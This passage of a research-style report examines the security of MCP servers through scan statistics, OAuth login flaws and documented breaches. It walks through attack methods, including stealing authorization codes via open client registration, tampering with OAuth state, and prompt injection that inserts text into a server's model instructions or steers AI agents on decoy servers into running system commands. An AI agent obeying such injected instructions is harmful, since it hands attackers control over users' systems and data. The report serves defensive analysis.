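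The next step is to confirm that a candidate really is an MCP server. The scanner sends `initialize`, the first message of the handshake in versions of MCP before July 2026. Without its housekeeping fields, it looks like this:

```
{"method": "initialize",
 "params": {"protocolVersion": "2024-11-05",
            "capabilities": {},
            "clientInfo": {"name": "ExampleClient", "version": "1.0.0"}}}
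```

An MCP server replies with its name, its protocol version and the features it supports, while an ordinary website returns an error or a web page. Zhou and colleagues used this difference to confirm 7,973 MCP servers among 28,715 candidates. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the confirmed servers and found one that did not offer MCP tools.

A server that completes the `initialize` handshake without a credential may still require one before a stranger can use it. It can require the credential for `tools/list`, or show its tools to everyone and require one only for `tools/call`. Most researchers stop at `tools/list`, because calling a tool might expose or change somebody's data. Their counts of "open" servers therefore mostly measure how many servers have a visible list of tools.

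Scanners will also have to change now that the handshake is gone. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients now request a server's capabilities with `server/discover`. A scanner that sends only the old handshake message will miss servers that support only the new version, so its count could fall even if no operator added a login.

### How many servers are open

Zhou and colleagues sorted the 7,973 servers by what they required from a caller:

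| Requirement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static token or API key is a fixed string that the client sends with each request. It can keep strangers out, but it gives users no standard way to log in and link their own accounts. OAuth provides one, so a server that handles many people's accounts usually needs it.

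The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers more closely. Most seemed to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one belonged to a customer management system. Although the operator had meant it for internal use, anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The flaw received a CVE number (CVE-2025-61510), which is unusual for a mistake in a single installation. The researchers do not give the size of their sample, so this case can't be used to estimate how often open servers expose sensitive data.

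The 7,973 servers probably include many duplicates, because Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of IP address and port as a server. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they set aside 387 as redundant, for example because several copies belonged to the same service. Another 32 needed no authentication. Removing duplicates from the whole dataset could raise or lower the 40.55% figure.

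Padilla's scan of July 2026 has a much higher headline figure, with 91.8% of 414 tested servers (380) lacking OAuth. That count includes any servers that required an API key instead, so the share that were open may be lower. Padilla nevertheless calls 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers". The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines the servers that required nothing with those that used static tokens or keys.

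Padilla reports the number of open servers for only one of four runs, on July 21, when 106 of 464 confirmed servers (22.8%) let a caller run tools without any credential. This share is well below the 40.55% reported by Zhou and colleagues, even though Padilla excluded servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, which biased the share upward. The most likely explanation is that Padilla counted servers that accept tool calls, while Zhou and colleagues judged authentication mainly from the handshake.

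The newest figures come from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a blog post written with AllMCPs, a directory that contacts the servers it lists. On November 30, 2026, 4,664 of the directory's 8,774 hosted servers (53%) showed their full list of tools to a caller without credentials. Another 34% enforced OAuth, and 6% used API keys. The share enforcing OAuth was higher (44%) among servers marked as official or verified by their owners.

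Other scans report how many open servers they found but not what share of all servers these were. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services that answered without a login on April 28, 2026. Censys had begun collecting this data only four days earlier, so the rise to more than 21,000 by May 6 is partly due to the scanner finding servers that were already online. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports an increase from 492 servers in July 2025 to 1,467 some months later. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* covers only servers that run on uvicorn, a Python web server program. The site Bloomberry looked at servers that companies host at addresses such as `mcp.yourcompany.com`.

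| Scan | Date | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | December 2025 | Likely MCP addresses, three paths each | About 1,000 open servers |
| Bloomberry | March 2026 | Servers at company addresses | 38.7% required no authentication |
| Censys | April 2026 | Public internet | 12,520 open services |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 confirmed servers | 40.55% required no authentication |
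| GuidePoint Security | June 2026 | Nearly 62,000 endpoints | 2,045 open servers |
| Padilla | July 21, 2026 | 464 confirmed servers | 22.8% ran tools without a credential |
| Aleinikov | November 30, 2026 | 8,774 servers in a directory | 53% showed their tools |

(The date for Cruz is that of a news report by SiliconANGLE (2025).)

The three shares that don't depend on tool calls lie between 39% and 53%. The highest is the latest, but it comes from a directory rather than an internet scan, so it is not good evidence that open servers are becoming more common. The method can greatly affect the result. In an early scan, the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers through Shodan, and all 119 that it checked by hand listed their tools to anyone.

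Some open servers are harmless or fake. Cruz found several that only let AI applications read public documentation. Censys found a server named `prod-corp-mcp-server` on 18 hosts. It offered what looked like a company's API keys, and Censys judged that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. Copies also inflate the totals. One news program appeared 260 times in GuidePoint's results, nearly always in the same data centre, and one IP address in the Censys data hosted 177 services.

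Other servers look dangerous. TrendAI found 70 hosts with a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs database queries, and at least three servers with a tool for patients' progress notes. GuidePoint lists 28 healthcare servers and three home-automation systems, on residential connections, that might let a stranger control smart locks. GuidePoint had Claude sort the servers into categories and checked only some of the results. Nobody ran the tools, so some of these servers may hold no real data or may require a credential at a later step.

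### An OAuth login, step by step

Requiring a login does not help if an attacker can redirect the result. Suppose again that Ana's desktop application connects to a remote server for her company's cloud storage. A complete OAuth login has seven steps:

1. **Discovery.** The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and says where to find the authorization server, the program that handles logins.
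2. **Registration.** The client gives the authorization server a return address, called the `redirect_uri`, and receives an identifier, the `client_id`. With Dynamic Client Registration, this happens automatically.
3. **The link.** The client creates a random secret, computes a scrambled version of it, and opens Ana's browser at a link containing the values shown below.
4. **Consent.** Ana logs in. A page tells her which application wants access, and she approves.
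5. **The code.** The authorization server sends her browser to the return address with a short-lived code and the `state` value from the link. The client checks that the `state` matches the one it sent.
6. **The token.** The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which checks them, cancels the code and returns an access token.
7. **Use.** The client attaches the token to every request to the MCP server.

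The link in step 3 carries values like these:

```
client_id      = c-4821
redirect_uri   = http://127.0.0.1:8976/callback
state          = k29xQ7
code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(secret))
```

The return address here is on Ana's computer, where the desktop application is waiting for the code. With PKCE, the client uses a new secret for each login, because a desktop application can't safely keep a permanent one.

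SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so an attacker who sees the scrambled value, `code_challenge`, in the link can't work out the secret from it. In step 6 the authorization server applies the same function to the secret it receives and compares the result with `code_challenge`. If they differ, it does not issue a token.

Many MCP servers need a second login because another service holds the user's data. A server for Notion, a note-taking service, must first check that Ana's client may use it, and then get her permission to read her Notion pages. In this second login, the MCP server acts as the client and Notion asks her for consent. Zhou and colleagues found this second login on 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they tested in depth.

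The second login can let an attacker bypass the user's consent. An MCP server often uses one fixed `client_id` with the other service for all its users. Once Ana has approved that identifier, a cookie in her browser may cause the service to skip the consent page next time. An attacker can register a client with the MCP server, using the attacker's own return address, and send Ana a link. If she opens it and the service skips the consent page, the attacker may receive an authorization code that she never agreed to give. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls this a "confused deputy" problem. An MCP server can prevent it by showing its own consent page whenever a new client appears.

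### Nine ways the login can fail

Zhou and colleagues tested for nine types of flaw. They used Visual Studio Code's Copilot as the client and recorded its traffic to link each login request to the code and token that followed. They checked for some flaws by inspecting the traffic alone, and for others by changing a value, such as the return address, and observing whether the server accepted it.

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
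|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| The client can omit or weaken PKCE | 81 (68.1%) |
| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 (60.5%) |
| The login accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| The login accepts a `client_id` that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| The first login uses PKCE but the second does not | 12 (10.1%) |
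| An attacker can change where the second login sends the result | 7 (5.9%) |
| A code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) |
| The `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 (2.5%) |

These counts add up to 335, but the paper gives the total as 325 and doesn't explain the difference. One or more of the counts may be slightly wrong.

**Open client registration.** One affected server gave AI coding tools access to an application's error reports. An attacker could register a client with their own website as the return address and receive a genuine `client_id`. They would then put the address and the `client_id` in a login link and persuade a victim to open it. When the victim approved the request on the real login page, the victim's browser would send the authorization code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and take over the victim's session. This flaw is CVE-2026-26390, and seven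 of the researchers' nine CVE numbers are for flaws of this type.

PKCE does not stop this attack, because the attacker starts the login and so knows the secret. The attack works only if the victim opens the link and approves the request.

It is debatable whether all 114 servers are defective in the usual sense. Automatic registration exists so that clients can connect without prior arrangement, and some legitimate clients run on websites and need an internet return address. Accepting any address is the most permissive use of this feature. Zhou and colleagues recommend a list of permitted addresses, which would protect users but block new clients until someone approved them. Client documents, now recommended over automatic registration in the Model Context Protocol, could also be published by an attacker, but the user would at least have a domain name to judge.

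On 81 servers, the authorization server accepted a login link that had no `code_challenge`, which PKCE requires, or one that used the `plain` method. If the client doesn't use PKCE, a stolen authorization code is enough to obtain a token. With `plain`, the challenge is the secret itself, so anyone who sees the link also has the secret.

When a server makes PKCE optional, the risk is greatest with clients that don't send a proper challenge, and the server ought to refuse them. If a client does send one and the server checks it, a thief still can't use a stolen authorization code.

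The researchers demonstrated this flaw on a server for editing documents and projects (CVE-2025-69898). They changed the return address in a login link to one an attacker could control and removed the PKCE values. The server sent the authorization code to the new address and would exchange it for a token without a secret. Accepting the changed address was the more serious fault, because an attacker who writes the whole link could include a PKCE challenge made from their own secret. Requiring PKCE alone would therefore probably not have prevented the attack.

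**Misleading consent pages.** The consent page is the user's one chance to notice that something is wrong, but on 72 servers it didn't show where the code would go. The researchers checked this by hand, opening test links in a browser.

The researchers worry mainly about return addresses on the user's own computer. Any program there can wait for a code at an address like `127.0.0.1:8976`, so a malicious program can pose as a familiar application. But they also assume in their threat model that the victim's device is not compromised, which rules out such a program. Omitting the return address from the consent page seems more dangerous when combined with open registration. If a link sends the code to an attacker's website, an unfamiliar domain on that page may be the only visible warning.

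The Model Context Protocol now requires authorization servers to display the hostname of the return address clearly, and recommends an extra warning when the address is only on the user's machine. Neither measure will help users who approve every request without reading it.

**Tampered routing state.** After a second login, the MCP server has to remember which client to send the user back to. Of the 81 servers with a second login, 40 stored this information inside the `state` value that travels through the user's browser. Decoded, the relevant part of such a value might look like this:

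```
Original:  {"redirect_uri": "http://127.0.0.1:8976/callback"}
Altered:   {"redirect_uri": "https://attacker.example/callback"}
```

One server with this flaw managed database projects and queries. An attacker could start a login, take the link that the MCP server generated for the other service, change the address inside `state` and send the link to a victim. The victim would log in to the genuine service, which would return a code to the genuine MCP server. The MCP server would then read the altered address and forward the victim's credentials to the attacker.

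Seven servers accepted an altered address. Zhou and colleagues recommend putting only a random string in `state` and keeping the address on the server. An attacker can still change the string, but the altered string will not match anything the server has stored.

### How 119 servers were left

Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the study's four categories. This result is easy to misread as a statement about all MCP servers. The researchers reached 119 by removing most of the OAuth servers they had found:

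| Reason for removal | Servers removed | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| (All OAuth servers) | | 2,428 |
| Did not advertise automatic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicates | 387 | 731 |
| Needed no authentication after all | 32 | 699 |
| Could not be tested | 573 | 126 |
| Sent a reply before the user had done anything | 7 | 119 |

Of the 573 servers the researchers could not test, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 had connection or other failures, and 50 advertised automatic registration but did not support it.

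The final group is 4.9% of the OAuth servers and 1.5% of all the servers in the study. All of its servers have automatic registration, and the most common flaw is in that feature. Servers that require manual registration can't have that flaw, though they may have others. Servers behind strict company controls also dropped out, and they may be better protected than average. The paper's discussion is confusing because it remarks that all 1,118 servers advertised automatic registration, when the researchers had selected them for that. Among all OAuth servers, 46% advertised it.

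The evidence for the 119 is fairly strong. The researchers checked each of their software's 379 alerts by hand and rejected 54. Most of the false alarms arose because the software followed only five redirects and missed checks that came later. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's, so a confirmed flaw means a server lacked a protection. In most cases they did not carry out a complete attack.

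OAuth mistakes are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and attackers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it. This makes a finding that every server has some flaw less surprising. The 68.1% rate for PKCE looks worse than the earlier 43%, but the two studies tested different groups of servers.

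### Padilla's attacks on live servers

Zhou and colleagues looked only at logins, while Padilla also tested the servers' tools for flaws. Padilla collected candidate servers from eleven sources, including Censys, Shodan and public directories, and confirmed 640 distinct servers in four runs between July 15 and July 24, 2026. Padilla fully tested 414 of them. The rest rejected the test messages, sent malformed replies or had gone offline.

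The testing program, Corvus, has 34 modules. Some only read a server's descriptions and settings, while others call its tools with hostile input, such as a shell command or the address of an internal system. Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Padilla manually reviewed findings that scored 70 or more.

Apart from authentication problems, Corvus most often reported servers accepting malformed messages (52 servers), tool poisoning (47), command injection (38) and schema bypass (31), in which a server fails to enforce its own rules for arguments. It reported server-side request forgery on 29 servers. These are automated signals, and Padilla warns that the counts may change as the modules improve. The confirmed results are 68 advisories, which are reports to developers about flaws that had passed the manual review. When Padilla wrote, 19 were public and 49 were still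 confidential to give developers time to fix the flaws.

In one of three public cases, Padilla tested lectorium-corpus-mcp, which searches a collection of documents, by entering text that makes a database condition true for every record. The reply was much larger than normal, which is good evidence of SQL injection. Padilla did not read or keep the documents.

In the second case, a server called epwforge had a tool that fetched any web address. Padilla gave it the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their access keys, and the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay shows that the server probably tried to connect. Padilla concludes that it could reach the keys, but a failed connection attempt can also cause a long delay. Accepting the address was still a flaw, and the developer now restricts the tool to approved sites.

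The third server, frootai, inserted the caller's text into the instructions for its own language model. Padilla added a line that imitated the start of new instructions, and the text appeared word for word in the model's replies. This confirms that outsiders could add text to the instructions, though getting the model to repeat a sentence is a weaker test than getting it to do something harmful. The developer has also fixed this flaw.

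Padilla's most alarming figure is 687 tools that can run shell commands "without access controls". Padilla identified them by names and descriptions such as `run_command` and did not run them all, so some may be dummies or may ask for a credential when called. Fewer than 687 servers may be involved, because one server can offer several of these tools.

The Censys report also gives the figure 687, but for the number of services, out of 12,520, that appear to offer control over a system. The match may be a coincidence, but the two figures should not be treated as independent confirmation of each other. Censys found only about 90 servers with a tool named `run_command`, `shell_exec` or something similar.

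Padilla writes that all testing took place on servers that required no authentication. This is hard to reconcile with the total of 414 tested servers, because only 106 of 464 were open in the largest run. The statement may refer to the handshake rather than to tool calls. Padilla worked alone, wrote the testing software and decided which findings were real, and acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias. Both programs are public, so other researchers can repeat the work.

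### Servers that disappear

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers on July 24. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished software and programs on developers' laptops. Servers that Corvus had rated critical were more likely to remain (32 of 41).

Some of the missing servers may have been online but failed to answer in time. The scanner confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers in four runs over nine days, though the first run used fewer sources. Two surveys of listed servers found far less turnover. In the AllMCPs data that Aleinikov reports, only 6% of the hosted servers from listings added in September 2026 were offline by November 30. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX Security studied 5,095 hostnames from three registries and found that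 just over 2% no longer led to any machine. A hostname can still lead to a machine after the MCP server is gone, so the OX figure is probably an underestimate. Still, the loss of two fifths in three days seems to be specific to Padilla's sample or scanner rather than typical of MCP servers.

Short-lived servers are harder to repair. By the time a researcher reports a flaw, the server may be offline, but that doesn't mean the flaw has been fixed, because the developer may put the same code online at a new address.

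An abandoned address can also endanger clients that still use it. OX found that some of the dead hostnames belonged to domains that anyone could buy. A buyer could set up a malicious server at the old address, and Ana's client might connect to it as before. Ana could not rely on a login to detect the change of owner, because a login protects the server from unknown callers.

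## Attacks that took place

Security reporters often use the word "attack" for four different things: a flaw, a researcher's demonstration of an attack, an attacker's attempt to use a flaw, and a loss of data or money. Most published evidence about MCP is of the first two kinds. Showing that an attacker tried to use a flaw requires other evidence, such as a server's logs, and showing that somebody lost data or money requires still more.

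### The breach at Mittwald

Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies, offered its customers an MCP server that connected AI assistants to mStudio, its control panel. The company's documentation, *How-To Playbooks*, describes assistants using the server to manage API tokens, SSH access, database users, mailboxes and domain settings. In autumn 2026, an attacker used a flaw in this server to break into 56 customer projects.

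Robert Meyer, Mittwald's managing director, published a timeline of the attack on November 7. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises it in English. The attacker first tested the flaw on October 21. From October 23 they registered test accounts, behaved much like an ordinary customer and tried some simple injection attacks. Such attacks can target databases and command shells as well as models. On October 27 the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on November 4, traced it to the MCP server and switched the server off.

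The attacker read session tokens, which a service issues after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Each token gave access to mStudio with its customer's rights, including every project that customer could access. Two-factor authentication did not prevent this, because Mittwald had checked the second factor before issuing the token. According to Mittwald, the attacker did not obtain any passwords.

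On November 5, Mittwald blocked the projects that showed traces of the attacker, disabled mStudio logins and SSH access, brought in outside forensic experts and informed the authorities. It also revoked all tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. Repeated scans found no further compromised projects, and logins resumed on November 7.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports that the company advised anyone who had used the MCP server after October 27 to assume a compromise, replace any passwords and keys stored in their projects, and look for SSH users they had not created. An SSH user created by the attacker could keep working after Mittwald revoked the token. Mittwald had found no customer data published online. It is telling customers individually whether the attacker retrieved files, databases or mailboxes, so the full harm isn't public.

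Attackers struck again on the night before November 12 through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald shut down its customer systems for a second time but found no evidence of access to its internal systems. MCP had no reported role in that attack.

Mittwald has confirmed the harm but not explained the flaw. By November 13, it had not published the detailed report it had promised for that week. According to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026), the error could be in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. If it is in a library, other companies' servers may have it too. Path traversal, command injection or a missing permission check could each have exposed the stolen tokens, so the theft alone does not show which kind of flaw it was.

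The evidence that the attacker used AI is weak. Meyer cites the attacker's speed, saying that in some cases "only seconds passed between steps" that would take a person much longer, but an ordinary script works that fast too. Martin asked Mittwald how it could tell AI from a script and got no immediate answer.

### Chainstack and Binance

In the same week, an intruder breached Chainstack, which runs blockchain nodes for its customers. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that the intruder first logged in to a test installation of Grafana, a monitoring program, that still had its default administrator password. Grafana can forward requests to other systems, and the intruder used this to reach internal services. One of them was an MCP server that required no authentication and had full administrator rights over the company's development cluster,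 a group of machines that run its software.

The intruder got in on October 26 and used machine identities (credentials that programs use to identify themselves) to reach parts of the production systems on October 29. The intruder then used a VPN key to reach the database network. Before Chainstack blocked the access on October 31, the intruder queried a database of customers' names, email addresses and password hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords. Chainstack says this data may have been exposed.

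It is unclear how much the MCP server contributed, because the intruder reached several internal services and could have found the credentials in any of them. The intruder reached the MCP server through Grafana, from inside the network. Internet scans of live servers would probably have missed it there, and the operator may well have thought that an internal server needed no login.

Chainstack found no sign that the intruder had exploited a software vulnerability. The weaknesses were a default password and a missing login. Chainstack also concluded "with high confidence" that the intruder had used ARTEX, an open-source framework for coordinating AI agents. Observatorio Blockchain's *Así fue el ataque con IA que expuso datos de clientes* (2026) therefore presents the breach as an AI attack. Chainstack's claim is more specific than Mittwald's because it names a program, but it concerns the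 attacker's tools rather than the weaknesses.

According to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026), Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain transactions, disclosed that an intruder using "offensive agentic techniques" had exposed the password hashes and live tokens of all its users. The same distinction applies here, because the intruder reportedly used AI but Trent mentions no flaw in an AI system.

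The largest theft of the autumn involved a company's own AI tool. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool was the only new element. These accounts do not establish which flaw gave the attackers control of the tool, so we can't yet attribute the theft to prompt injection, improper authentication or any other kind of flaw.

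### Malicious packages

Some attackers persuade people to install their code instead of exploiting a flaw. Postmark, a service for sending email, has an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 somebody copied its code and published it under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that the copy contained one extra line, which added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient (BCC) of every email.

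The package appeared on September 15, and version 1.0.16, which contained the extra line, followed two days later, according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*. Users had downloaded the package 1,643 times before npm removed it. The copied messages could include invoices and password reset links, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*.

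Few of the defences against prompt injection would have helped. The model wrote an ordinary tool call with the recipient the user wanted, and the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. If Ana had approved each email, the approval box would have shown her nothing unusual. A host that checked for changed tool descriptions would have missed the attack, because the attacker only had to change the server's code.

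Idan Dardikman of Koi Security, which reported the package, spoke of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails". That may be right, but the 1,643 downloads don't prove it, since some people who installed the package may never have sent an email through it.

SmartLoader, an established malware operation, spent three months building a network of five fake GitHub accounts, then submitted an altered MCP server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, to a legitimate registry. UpGuard dates the attack to February 2026. The server worked normally while it ran a program that stole browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

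The compromise of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface, had far more victims than either of these attacks. A group called TeamPCP got malicious code into versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which sent cloud credentials and other keys to the attackers, according to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*. Netzwoche's *Hacker erbeuten mit gefälschter KI-Bibliothek Anmeldedaten bekannter Grosskonzerne* (2026) reports that almost 2,500 organisations were affected and that a leaked archive of the stolen data contained login details. The group had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner, so it was not looking only for AI software, but a library that handles keys for many AI services is a good place to steal them.

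### Exploited flaws in AI software

Attackers also exploited a flaw in LiteLLM itself, a command injection vulnerability tracked as CVE-2026-42271. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that on June 8, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of exploitation.

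The flaw was in a feature for testing an MCP server before saving it, and any logged-in user could exploit it. It affected versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 (The Hacker News, 2026). Criminals exploited a design problem that OX Security had already found in many products: a configuration that can start any program.

The security company Wiz observed attacks on the decoy servers it runs for LiteLLM, Langflow and other AI software. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who submitted a fake MCP server whose start command was a short program. The program downloaded and started a cryptominer, which uses the victim's machine to earn cryptocurrency. The program then deleted the files and sent a correct MCP greeting, so LiteLLM reported a successful connection test. The attackers also received the output of their commands through MCP, in the description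 of an invented tool.

The login requirement gave limited protection because some LiteLLM installations still use the default master key, `sk-1234`. Attackers can also skip the login by combining the flaw with one in Starlette, a web library (CVE-2026-48710). Wiz writes that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to this combination. That link is less certain than the exploitation, since GCVE's (2026) copy of CISA's entry lists ransomware use as "Unknown".

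Wiz also reports that attackers exploited an authentication flaw in LiteLLM's MCP gateway (CVE-2026-59822). When the gateway failed to validate a token, it gave the caller unrestricted access, so even a single letter worked as a password. In Wiz's example, the caller used the token `x` to request a list of available models. This looks like an attacker testing for access, and it doesn't show that anyone went on to use the MCP tools.

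On the Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder called `.claude`, which an administrator might easily think was legitimate because Anthropic's coding agent uses that name for its settings folder. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) reports attacks outside MCP, on a server-side request forgery flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning models. The flaw can expose cloud credentials to callers who have not logged in.

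### What attackers do with an open server

An early test suggested that criminals were ignoring MCP. In 2025, the company GreyNoise set up three kinds of decoy MCP server: one open, one that required a key, and one that deliberately exposed a key. It saw no exploitation attempts specific to MCP, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025).

The picture was different by the following summer. Between May and July 2026, researchers ran an open MCP server as a decoy, and OffSeq gives their results:

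| Behaviour | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Contacted the decoy | About 1,000 |
| Used the MCP protocol | 596 |
| Exploited the server | 24 |
| Searched for credentials | 19 |
| Tried to escape from the container | 4 |

The 24 sources ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked in the server's store of secrets 248 times. Somebody later tried three of the planted credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the owner's expense. Techzine describes a criminal operation that resold such access, and lists MCP servers without access controls among the systems that attackers exploit. It reports that attempts begin within hours of a server appearing in search engines such as Shodan.

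The two decoy studies suggest that open MCP servers went from being a curiosity to a target within a year, though the comparison is imperfect because the later server offered tools that were plainly worth abusing. Attackers don't need a coding defect to abuse an open server with a command tool, so many of these attacks would leave no bug to patch.

Counting all 1,000 sources as attackers would overstate the number of exploiters about fortyfold. Most of the other sources may have been search engines or researchers doing surveys.

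### Prompt injection by criminals

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection many times, but confirmed criminal use is hard to find. The best candidate comes from Wiz's decoys, where attackers sent requests to LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED that were apparently meant to make an AI agent run a system command. The command looked up a unique web address belonging to the attacker, so the lookup showed the attacker that the agent had run it, even if the attacker couldn't see the agent's reply. Wiz calls this "blind prompt injection". The successful sessions ended with a cryptominer on the decoy.

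Wiz did not capture the prompts. It published an example reconstructed from the programs that ran on the decoys and from known injection techniques. An attacker could leave the same traces by reaching a command-running feature directly, without prompt injection. Node-RED, for instance, is a general automation tool that can run commands with no model involved. Prompt injection is therefore a plausible interpretation of the attempts to run commands, which are themselves well documented. Because the targets were decoys, no customer lost anything in the recorded sessions.

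Criminals may still be using prompt injection undetected. Unless the host kept the document that misled the model, an investigator would see only that a user's assistant read a file and sent a message.

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. The security company VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). More than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, which would mean some 1,400 exploited flaws. The share has stayed level while the total more than doubled, which implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too.

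It is tempting to apply the 1.4% to MCP, but the collections of MCP flaws are too small to test it. Shi and colleagues gathered 53. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, the expected number of exploited flaws would be 0.7, and the chance of finding none at all would be:

```
(1 − 0.014)^53 ≈ 0.47
```

A collection would therefore be about as likely to contain at least one exploited flaw as to contain none. Neither result would show that attackers treat MCP software differently from other software.

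The percentage also leaves out much of the harm because it is based on recorded vulnerabilities. Chainstack's open server and the `postmark-mcp` package were not vulnerabilities of that kind, and Mittwald's flaw had no published number by mid-November. Of the attacks on MCP software described here, only those on LiteLLM's numbered flaws clearly belong in such a count.

### Why the record is incomplete

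Victims often lack the logs needed to notice an attack. MCP doesn't require servers to log tool calls, and a program on a laptop may keep no record at all. Attackers also remove evidence, as the LiteLLM miners did by deleting their files. Mittwald had logs and staff to read them but still took eight days to notice an intruder imitating a customer.

Victims who do notice an attack may not have to report it, because reporting duties vary by country and tend to concern personal data or essential services. A developer whose access key is stolen through a malicious connector will probably just replace the key. Even a company that reports promptly can leave out the technical cause, as Mittwald has so far, and the incident then can't be classified under any of the five labels.

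Security companies fill some of the gaps in the record of attacks with decoy servers, but these attract only attackers who search for exposed ones. They won't record an employee misusing an internal tool or a poisoned document sent to one chosen victim. The companies also sell protection against what they find, so they have more reason to publish alarming results than dull ones.

The handful of confirmed breaches could mean that attacks on MCP are rare, or that most of them go unseen. The number of incidents is also a poor guide to harm, since one incident, the LiteLLM compromise, affected nearly 2,500 organisations. Calculating a rate of compromise requires the number of systems at risk. In Mittwald's case, 56 projects were compromised, but the published accounts do not give the total connected to the MCP server, so the share compromised is unknown.
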